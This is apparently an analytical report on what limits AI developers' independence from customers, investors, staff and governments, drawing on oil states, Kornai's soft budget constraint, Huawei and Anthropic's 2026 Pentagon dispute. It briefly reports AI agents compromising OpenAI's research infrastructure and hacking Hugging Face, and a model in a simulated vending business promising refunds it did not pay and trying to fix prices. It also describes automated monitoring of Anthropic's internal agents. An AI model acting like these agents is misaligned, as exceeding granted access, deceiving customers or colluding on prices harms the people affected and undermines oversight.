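Cunningham and colleagues think the current return is about 9% per index point. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen about 16 points since February 2025, which works out to a compounded increase of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and if the true figure were two, the return would be only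 about 4% per point. But the average hides a recent rise, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

A developer that crossed this threshold would still have to pay for its computing, which the definition holds fixed. Anthropic likewise writes in *When AI builds itself* that, "given enough compute", it expects the trend to lead to AI that can develop its own successor. When Cunningham and colleagues add money to their model, better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which buys chips, which produce better AI. Customers and investors can weaken this cycle by leaving. Cunningham and colleagues say investors finance most of what AI laboratories spend, although customers' payments now come close to covering Anthropic's operating costs.

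The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could get much better at narrow tasks without improving much at anything customers pay for. The developer would then do research faster but earn little more, and would depend on investors as much as before.

On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the company also warns in the filing that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models advance faster than it can develop safety measures for them. A developer that expects to lose customers unless it automates quickly has a commercial reason to accept that risk, so in this case market pressure works against caution.

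### What agents earn when they work alone

Researchers have also given AI agents money or paid work and recorded what they earned.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude sold some goods for less than they cost and gave discounts to people who asked. That autumn, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money in Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested agents on projects that human freelancers had already completed for pay. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates a year of running a vending machine business.

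| Test | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, 2025 | About $1,000 | Under $800 after a month |
| Alpha Arena, 2025 | $10,000 for each of six models | Two gained and four lost 31–63%; the total fell from $60,000 to about $43,000 |
| Remote Labor Index, 2025 | 240 projects worth about $144,000 | The best agent did acceptable work worth about $1,700 |
| Vending-Bench, early 2026 | $500 in a simulation | Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average |

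Developers have released much stronger models since, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can earn now. Results were already improving at the time. By the end of 2025, newer versions of Claude, with better tools and stricter procedures, had mostly stopped losing money in the office shop. But the profits are tiny next to a developer's costs, and simulated customers don't react to bad treatment as real ones would. Andon Labs reported that, in simulation, Opus 4.6 promised refunds it didn't pay and tried to fix prices with competitors, which could drive away a real business's customers.

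AI work that people direct is worth far more than work AI does on its own. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, it estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over those seven months. This value is what the work would cost to buy. The person directing the work keeps most of the benefit, and Anthropic earns only what that person pays for the tool.

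Trading would give an AI developer the most independence, since its trading partners don't know whose system they are dealing with and can't boycott it. DeepSeek's parent made its money this way. But the sums are probably too small for a developer of Anthropic's scale. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, which would cover less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the coming year. A developer's AI would have to beat every existing trading firm by a wide margin, and its profits would shrink as rivals' systems caught up.

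### Selling a model or keeping it

A developer with a very good model can sell access to it or use it to do profitable work directly. In most industries, selling earns more. A bank has depositors, records and a licence, so it can do far more with a fraud-detection system than an AI developer could. Selling also lets the developer earn money from thousands of businesses that it couldn't run. Customers gain as well, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that chatbots are worth much more to their users than developers earn from them.

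It makes sense for a developer to keep a model to itself when the model's value depends on other people not having it. A trading strategy stops working when everyone uses it. Letting competitors use the developer's best research model helps them catch up, partly because they can train their own systems on its outputs.

Developers can sell their previous model while using the newest one in-house, and CSET notes that they often do this for a time before releasing it. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month from its current model and would earn $7 billion from a new one. Holding the new one back for six months would cost it $12 billion in sales. If a rival releases an equally good model after three months and the developer's monthly revenue falls to $3 billion, the cost rises to $18 billion, because each of the last three months costs $4 billion instead of $2 billion. The in-house work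 would have to be worth an average of $3 billion a month to justify this. It would also be worth less after the rival's release, since anyone could then buy a comparable model.

Competition limits how long a developer can profitably hold a model back when at least one rival is close behind and willing to sell. If all the leading developers kept their best models to themselves, none would lose customers by doing so.

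### Withholding for safety and withholding for profit

Anthropic has kept some restrictions on its Mythos models since it delayed the first one over its hacking ability. Observer reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November as variants of one model, and that only organisations verified through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research can use Mythos. Because the public can buy Fable, Anthropic gives up much less revenue than if it withheld the whole model.

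Outsiders can't see a company's motives for withholding a model, but they can look at how the company uses it. The developer can reasonably keep using the model in-house if the danger is misuse by criminals, but in-house use is part of the problem if the danger comes from the model itself or from AI building more powerful AI. Anthropic's engineers were reporting the fourfold gain from their AI tools while the early Mythos model was restricted. This fits a genuine worry about hackers, but the restriction may also have given the company a research advantage over everyone without access.

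| | Withholding for safety | Withholding for profit |
|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Limited too, if the model itself is the danger | As much as possible |
| Outsiders with access | Those who can show a safe and useful purpose | Those who pay most and don't compete |
| When release comes | When a stated safeguard works | When a rival catches up |

OpenAI restricted its own AI development in the summer of 2026. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it ran Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week the computing it devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. A company trying to keep a commercial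 advantage for itself would be unlikely to do this.

However, OpenAI found other uses for most of the freed chips within a week. It reports that computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. This also matters for boycotts because, in the section on formal reasoning, losing customers hurt a developer less if it had a good use for the capacity they freed. But OpenAI's figures don't show how valuable the replacement work was.

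Restricted access, whatever its purpose, also gives a developer more power over its customers. A security company that depends on Mythos and can't get anything as good elsewhere has a strong reason not to criticise Anthropic in public.

### Competing with customers

A developer can also keep more of the profit by moving into its customers' markets. Anthropic sells AI to makers of coding tools such as Cursor, and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. If Anthropic charges $100 for AI that costs it $15 to provide, a tool maker has to charge its users more than $100 to make a profit, while Anthropic could charge $80 and still earn $65. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

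Developers sometimes drop customers. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic evidently preferred losing the revenue to supplying a rival. Tool makers can switch to another developer or build their own models, as Cursor has begun to do.

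Selling directly to users also weakens the pressure a single large customer can apply. If a big tool maker's users move to Claude Code, the same revenue comes from many people and companies, who would have to organise a boycott to apply as much pressure as the tool maker could alone.

### Staff who can leave

Employees can also discipline a developer by leaving, and they often know about conduct that customers can't see. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. No boycott or divestment campaign has changed a developer's course so quickly. But staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable shares, used it to bring back an executive the board distrusted.

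In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with adding to public anxiety about AI. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Staff can also press their employers without resigning, as they did in July with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title that called for the industry to slow down, and Altman also urged a slower pace.

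The letter is some evidence that executives listen to their staff, but other events that summer may also have influenced them. OpenAI's agents had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, and Coxon resigned only days before the essay appeared. Anthropic also conceded fairly little. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company but, on Mowshowitz's reading, did not promise to slow down alone. The boycotted firms that withdrew an advertisement made a similarly small concession.

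Staff have this influence because developers can't yet replace them. Automation could at first make the remaining staff more powerful. If 100 people each do 1% of a developer's research, one resignation cuts output by 1% until the company finds a replacement. If AI does 90% of the work and ten people do the rest, and the AI's work is useless until they have checked it, one resignation holds up a tenth of all the research. Anthropic's shortage of code reviewers suggests that something like this is already happening.

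A company can more easily choose ten people for their loyalty than 100, and more easily pay them enough to stay. According to The Decoder, in one of the futures Anthropic describes, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If AI could also check the work, the last employees would lose their influence quite suddenly, shortly after having more of it than ever. Like customers and investors, staff would do better to ask for binding commitments while the company still needs them.

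Automation also means that fewer people see what a company is doing. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that one automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. An agent that found its employer doing something dangerous might refuse to help, but it couldn't resign, and the company would decide who read its objection.

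## Oil states, rescued firms and government backing of AI developers

Every AI developer still depends on customers, investors or staff, but some governments need little money from taxpayers. These governments, called rentier states, get most of their money from a resource such as oil. Suppose two rulers each spend 100 a year. One raises all of it in taxes, and the other raises 10 in taxes and 90 from oil. If a fifth of taxpayers stop paying, the first loses 20 and the second loses 2.

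### What oil money does to accountability

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research on oil states and thought there was robust evidence that petroleum does three kinds of harm. It makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some types of corruption and, under certain conditions, is linked to the start of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The first matters most here because a dictator who can't be removed is the closest political equivalent to a founder with voting control.

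Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies covered short periods and could not rule out other causes. A country with weak courts and little industry may end up both reliant on oil and under a dictator, without the oil having caused the dictatorship. They gathered data going back to 1800, followed changes within each country, and found no systematic sign that reliance on natural resources promotes dictatorship. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states they studied had become more democratic.

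Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with at least $100 of oil income per person, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500. They also pointed out that the 53 states show nothing without a comparison group, just as patients who recover after taking a drug might have recovered faster without it. The oil states made much less progress towards democracy than the rest.

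They explain the date by pointing out that governments did not get most of the money before then. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the income went to rulers. The timing fits, though many countries without oil, such as those of Eastern Europe, became democratic around the end of the Cold War for other reasons.

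If this is right, a valuable resource gives independence only to whoever keeps the profit. Anthropic still pays so much of its revenue to its computing suppliers that it is closer to an oil country of the 1950s than to one of the 1980s. It would become more like an oil country of the 1980s if it could make its own chips or its suppliers had to compete harder for its business.

Oil has not harmed democracy in every country. *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared individual countries with a weighted mix of similar ones and found that those already fairly democratic were not harmed. Norway, which found its large oil fields in 1969, is the familiar example. Its experience suggests that rules made before the money arrives can survive it. The case for early commitments from AI developers rests on the same assumption.

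### Two rulers with similar oil income

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) uses the pair to show how differently such rulers can treat their people.

| | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births | 159 | 9 | 32 |
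| Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths per 1,000 births | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Oman cut its child death rate by 94%, and Equatorial Guinea cut its infant death rate by 59%. The infant rate covers only the first year of life, but including older children would make Equatorial Guinea's figure worse. Some of the gap arises because Oman exported oil throughout the period, while Equatorial Guinea's large oil income began only in the 1990s. That later start doesn't explain why Equatorial Guinea's death rate was still above the regional average after about fifteen years of oil wealth.

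Some researchers expected rulers of oil states to spend oil money on welfare to keep the population quiet. Others expected neglect, since a ruler with oil gains little from a healthy and educated workforce and may fear one. Eibl and Hertog argue that neglect is the default and that rulers become generous when an organised mass movement tries to take over the central government. Oman faced a rebellion of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, and its ruler used welfare to draw support away from it. Oil money let him pay for both soldiers and clinics.

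In a test on other countries, secondary-school enrolment in the fifteen years after such a threat began was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that faced one than in oil states that did not. Inequality in health care and education also fell, but the evidence on primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect. Rulers usually respond to them with military force, and better public services do not satisfy people who want their own state.

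*When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* offers a rival explanation. It finds that oil does more harm under autocrats who expect to lose power soon, because they spend the money on their supporters instead of on public goods such as schools. This does not explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea very well, since both rulers stayed in power for decades, unless Equatorial Guinea's leader kept expecting a coup.

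### How far the comparison with a company goes

Like the ruler of an oil state, an AI developer with a large independent income would treat people who brought it no money according to its own wishes and whether they could threaten it. It could also afford to respond to a threat in two ways at once, for example by lobbying against a law while giving the public a free chatbot.

Eibl and Hertog expect brief demonstrations and riots to have little lasting effect, because a ruler responds to organisations that recruit, learn and keep up the pressure. A weekend of angry uninstalls is more like a riot than a campaign by such an organisation. They also expect quarrels within the elite to do little for the public, since a ruler can settle them by sharing money with a few people. A developer could similarly settle a dispute with its most valuable engineers by paying them more.

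The comparison between oil states and AI developers fails because their leaders face different threats. Omanis could have overthrown their sultan, but customers cannot overthrow Anthropic's founders. The nearest equivalent is a hostile government, so a mass movement would have to frighten politicians before it could threaten the company. An oil ruler has no government above him. Customers can also switch to a rival developer, while most subjects of a dictator would have to leave the country to escape his rule.

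### Firms that expect a rescue

Some companies already don't depend on their customers because a government keeps them in business. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied such companies under socialism, and in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) he called their situation a soft budget constraint. A firm that made losses could expect a subsidy, a tax cut, an easy loan or permission to raise prices. It rarely closed, so its managers learned little from its losses about whether to change course.

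Kornai noticed that these managers were not free. They spent their effort on ministries instead of buyers because the ministries set the size of their subsidies. In his later work on Hungary's reforms, he described firms as having a dual dependence, on the officials above them and on the customers and suppliers alongside them. The officials mattered more as the budget constraint softened.

The rule for when a firm gives way to departing customers can include this. Let r be the share of the lost money that the firm expects the state to replace. The firm then concedes when

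v × (1 − r) × (money lost each year) > B

As before, v is the weight the holder gives to money and B is the value of the disputed conduct. In the earlier example, the conduct was worth 4 a year and the departing customers 6, so a holder who gave money full weight conceded. If the firm expects the state to replace half of the loss, it counts only 3, which is less than the conduct is worth, and carries on.

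Governments often promise not to rescue failing firms. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explained why lenders find such promises hard to keep. Suppose a government has lent a developer 50, and the developer will fail unless it gets another 20, in which case it can repay 30. The government loses 40 on the two loans together, but once the first 50 is spent, it is better off lending the other 20 to get back 30. A developer that expects this can take more risk from the start.

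A developer's failure would also harm its customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, in which 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects companies' tools, so it has an interest in the result, and executives may exaggerate. But if even a tenth of large companies were in that position, a government would find it hard to let a leading developer close.

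Such backing also protects a developer from pressure by investors. If a lender would charge 9% on a $10 billion loan but only 5% with a government guarantee, the guarantee saves the developer $400 million a year. By the earlier calculation for a single developer, investors holding a fifth of all invested money would have to shun it to raise its costs on the same sum by $36 million a year. A modest guarantee could therefore save a developer about eleven times what a very successful divestment campaign would cost it.

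### Huawei after its suppliers left

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, shows how much a large firm can survive when its government wants it to. In May 2019 the United States barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones, which made the phones hard to sell outside China. In 2020 the United States extended the ban to foreign factories that used American tools, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. Britain ordered its phone networks to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027.

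Huawei's annual reports give the following figures, in billions of yuan.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 59 |
| 2019 | 859 | 63 |
| 2020 | 891 | 65 |
| 2021 | 637 | 114 |
| 2022 | 642 | 36 |
| 2023 | 704 | 87 |
| 2024 | 862 | 63 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021 and took three more years to get back to within about 3% of its peak. The consumer business, mainly phones, lost half its revenue in one year. Profit rose in 2021 only because Huawei sold businesses, including its cheaper phone brand, Honor, which a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen had agreed to buy in November 2020. Some of the fall in revenue therefore came from selling Honor rather than from customers going elsewhere.

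The state's contribution is hard to estimate. Huawei reported government grants of 6.6 billion yuan in 2022 and 7.3 billion in 2023, about 1% of its revenue each year and far less than the 255 billion yuan of revenue it lost in 2021. But grants were probably the smallest part of the help. China's state-owned phone companies kept buying large quantities of Huawei's equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group whose members compete with Huawei, claimed in 2023 that the company was receiving about $30 billion in state funding for chip factories. In August of that year, Huawei launched a phone with an advanced chip made in China by SMIC, which is partly state-owned.

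Huawei also had large savings and spent about a quarter of its 2022 revenue on research, far more than the grants would have paid for. So the case does not show that state support alone saved it. Its accounts do show that it came to depend more on China, which provided about 52% of its revenue in 2018 and 71% in 2024. Many of those sales were to ordinary Chinese phone buyers, who could still leave, but Huawei had far less business elsewhere to rely on if Beijing turned against it.

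The lost sales did not obviously change Huawei's conduct. The American charges against the company included evading sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets. In 2021 Meng Wanzhou, its finance chief and the founder's daughter, admitted misleading a bank about its business in Iran, as part of a deal that let her go home after nearly three years under house arrest in Canada. Huawei kept fighting the charges. Its experience is a weak test of whether protest works, however, because most of the suppliers and customers who left did so on government orders, and some would gladly have stayed.

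### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to change the conduct of Anthropic, an American AI developer, first as a customer and then with its legal powers. Anthropic had worked with the military since June 2024 and says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

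A few days before the talks collapsed in late February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed forcing Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders. That would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Instead, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

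In his announcement, Hegseth told everyone who did business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this would have cut the company off from a chip supplier vital to its survival. The formal notice of 5 March was much narrower. On Anthropic's reading, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, so a defence contractor could keep using Claude for its other work.

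Anthropic sued, and the Pentagon's use of two separate laws led to two opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
| Result | Struck down, with a permanent ban on enforcing it | Upheld by two judges to one |
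| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might fail it in an operation |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She called this unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The appeals court relied on different facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court held that the Pentagon reasonably feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that Anthropic's intentions didn't matter. The dissenting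 judge thought the law required malice.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that, under the appeals court's reasoning, the government could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with its aims. Limiting what the military may do with its AI is one of the few ways a developer can restrain a government, but on that reading it would also give the government a legal reason to exclude the developer. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

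The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

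The government also interfered with sales to everyone else. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a software executive quoted by ITPro, the order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and switching the models off for everybody was the only way to comply in time. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, but that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors this could happen again. While the restrictions lasted, the order had the same effect as a boycott by every customer of those models.

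### What the dispute cost each side

In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives estimated the damage from the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). The company expected to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from the Pentagon itself. It had expected more than $500 million in public-sector revenue in 2026, some or all of which might disappear if defence contractors left too. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said the total loss in 2026 could reach "multiple billions of dollars".

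If Anthropic lost $2 billion in total, that was more than thirteen times what the Pentagon had been expected to pay. Most of the difference would come from customers who had no dispute with Anthropic. One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. Talks with financial firms worth about $180 million ran into trouble, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers wrote to ask how dealing with Anthropic might affect them.

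These executives were asking a judge to stop the government, so they had good reason to emphasize the harm. Anthropic's revenue kept rising quickly afterwards. Some customers may have stayed away without this being visible in the total revenue. The rush to Claude after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement also suggests that some of the growth came from people who preferred Anthropic because it had refused.

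The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude, and kept using it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed. By mid-June, more than three months after the designation, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer depend on one supplier, according to Fortune (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all use. In May, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government.

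Anthropic had not given up either exclusion by late November, which the rule for conceding explains fairly well. The direct loss was small, the founders clearly valued the two limits a great deal, and the company would probably have lost staff and some of the customers it had just won if it had conceded. Its financial strength helped it hold out.

### How much governments pay AI developers

Governments buy very little of what the leading developers sell. Anthropic's expected $500 million from the public sector is about 1.5% of its revenue at the first-half rate and under 1% at the third-quarter rate. Its expected Pentagon revenue is about 0.5% at the first-half rate. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of the year. At that pace, its interest for the year would be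 about four times its expected public-sector revenue.

Even if OpenAI's entire Pentagon agreement were paid out in a single year, it would be about half a percent of the company's revenue at the August rate. Civilian revenue was small by design, since in August 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 a year, presumably in the hope of larger contracts later. These figures exclude sales to contractors, hospitals and universities that are partly publicly funded, so the true share of revenue from public money is higher, but nobody publishes it.

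xAI is the exception, through its parent. SpaceX launches astronauts for NASA and satellites for the Pentagon. In June 2025 Elon Musk expected SpaceX to earn about $15.5 billion that year, including $1.1 billion from NASA, or 7%, before counting any military work. That month he and Trump fell out in public. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and the contracts survived as well. At that point each side would have lost something it could not quickly replace.

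### Shares, loans and guarantees

A government can also own part of a developer. The American government had not bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic by the start of 2026, but it had bought into another technology company. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive in grants. Two weeks earlier Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, but he praised him once the deal was agreed. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

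Other states already own shares in AI developers. Singapore's fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024. In China, funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025, and the French state's investment bank has backed Mistral. In a memo to staff that Wired obtained in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why money from the Gulf worried him. He thought an investor with no formal power could still gain influence because the company hopes it will invest again in the next round.

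Loans and guarantees have been more controversial. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips. She retracted the remark after criticism, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Public money also reaches the industry indirectly. In November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft is to buy the power.

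Sacks reasoned that other developers would take the place of any that failed. That is a good argument against rescuing one of several equal companies, but it is weaker if one developer is well ahead, or if all of them are in trouble because demand for AI has fallen. A shortfall at Anthropic or OpenAI would also hurt chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders. By Dewatripont and Maskin's logic, a government's promise not to rescue a company is hardest to keep when a shortfall would do such wide damage.

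### One backer that can also give orders

A developer that lived on government money would still face outside pressure. Suppose customers pay a developer 50 a year and the state pays 20. The state wants to use the developer's AI in a way that would drive away customers who pay 12. If the state would withdraw its money when refused, refusing costs 20 and agreeing costs 12, so the developer agrees unless refusing is worth more than 8 a year to it. If the state paid only 1, refusing would be cheaper. Anthropic was much closer to this second position, and its founders would have faced a very different decision if the Pentagon had provided a quarter of its revenue.

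A state can influence a developer through more than its spending. A customer can only withdraw its own money, but the American government could also scare off other customers, threaten a chip supply and stop sales of particular models. Its power over Anthropic in 2026 was therefore far larger than its share of the company's revenue, about 1%, would suggest. This makes the government the one outsider with real power over a developer that no longer needs customers or investors, as long as the developer has buildings, staff or suppliers within its reach.

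A government won't necessarily use that power to make AI safer. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was over the company's limits on surveillance and weapons, and the government used its leverage to remove them. Officials might use the same tools to enforce safety rules that the public wants, and the June export order may have had a safety motive. Anyone who relies on state power to discipline AI developers also has to consider what limits the state. In the San Francisco case, a court restrained the government on the company's behalf.

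Heavy backing can also weaken a state's control over a developer. A government that has lent a developer billions and runs its offices on the developer's software will hesitate to shut it down. The Pentagon needed months to replace one supplier, even though several rivals were available. It might not have managed at all if there had been only one supplier, or if it had already moved more of its work to AI. The Chinese government is in a similar position with Huawei, because it has put so much into the company that it could hardly let it fail.

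For the public, the worst combination would be a government that earns most of its income from AI companies and needs little from its citizens, the outcome Drago and Laine fear. Norway shows that a country can handle this kind of income better. The state owns about two-thirds of the country's main oil company, Equinor, and puts its oil income into a fund, from which governments normally aim to spend about 3% a year. Parliament sets the terms, and voters can replace it. Norwegians had that parliament long before they had oil, and they got their share without needing to boycott Equinor.
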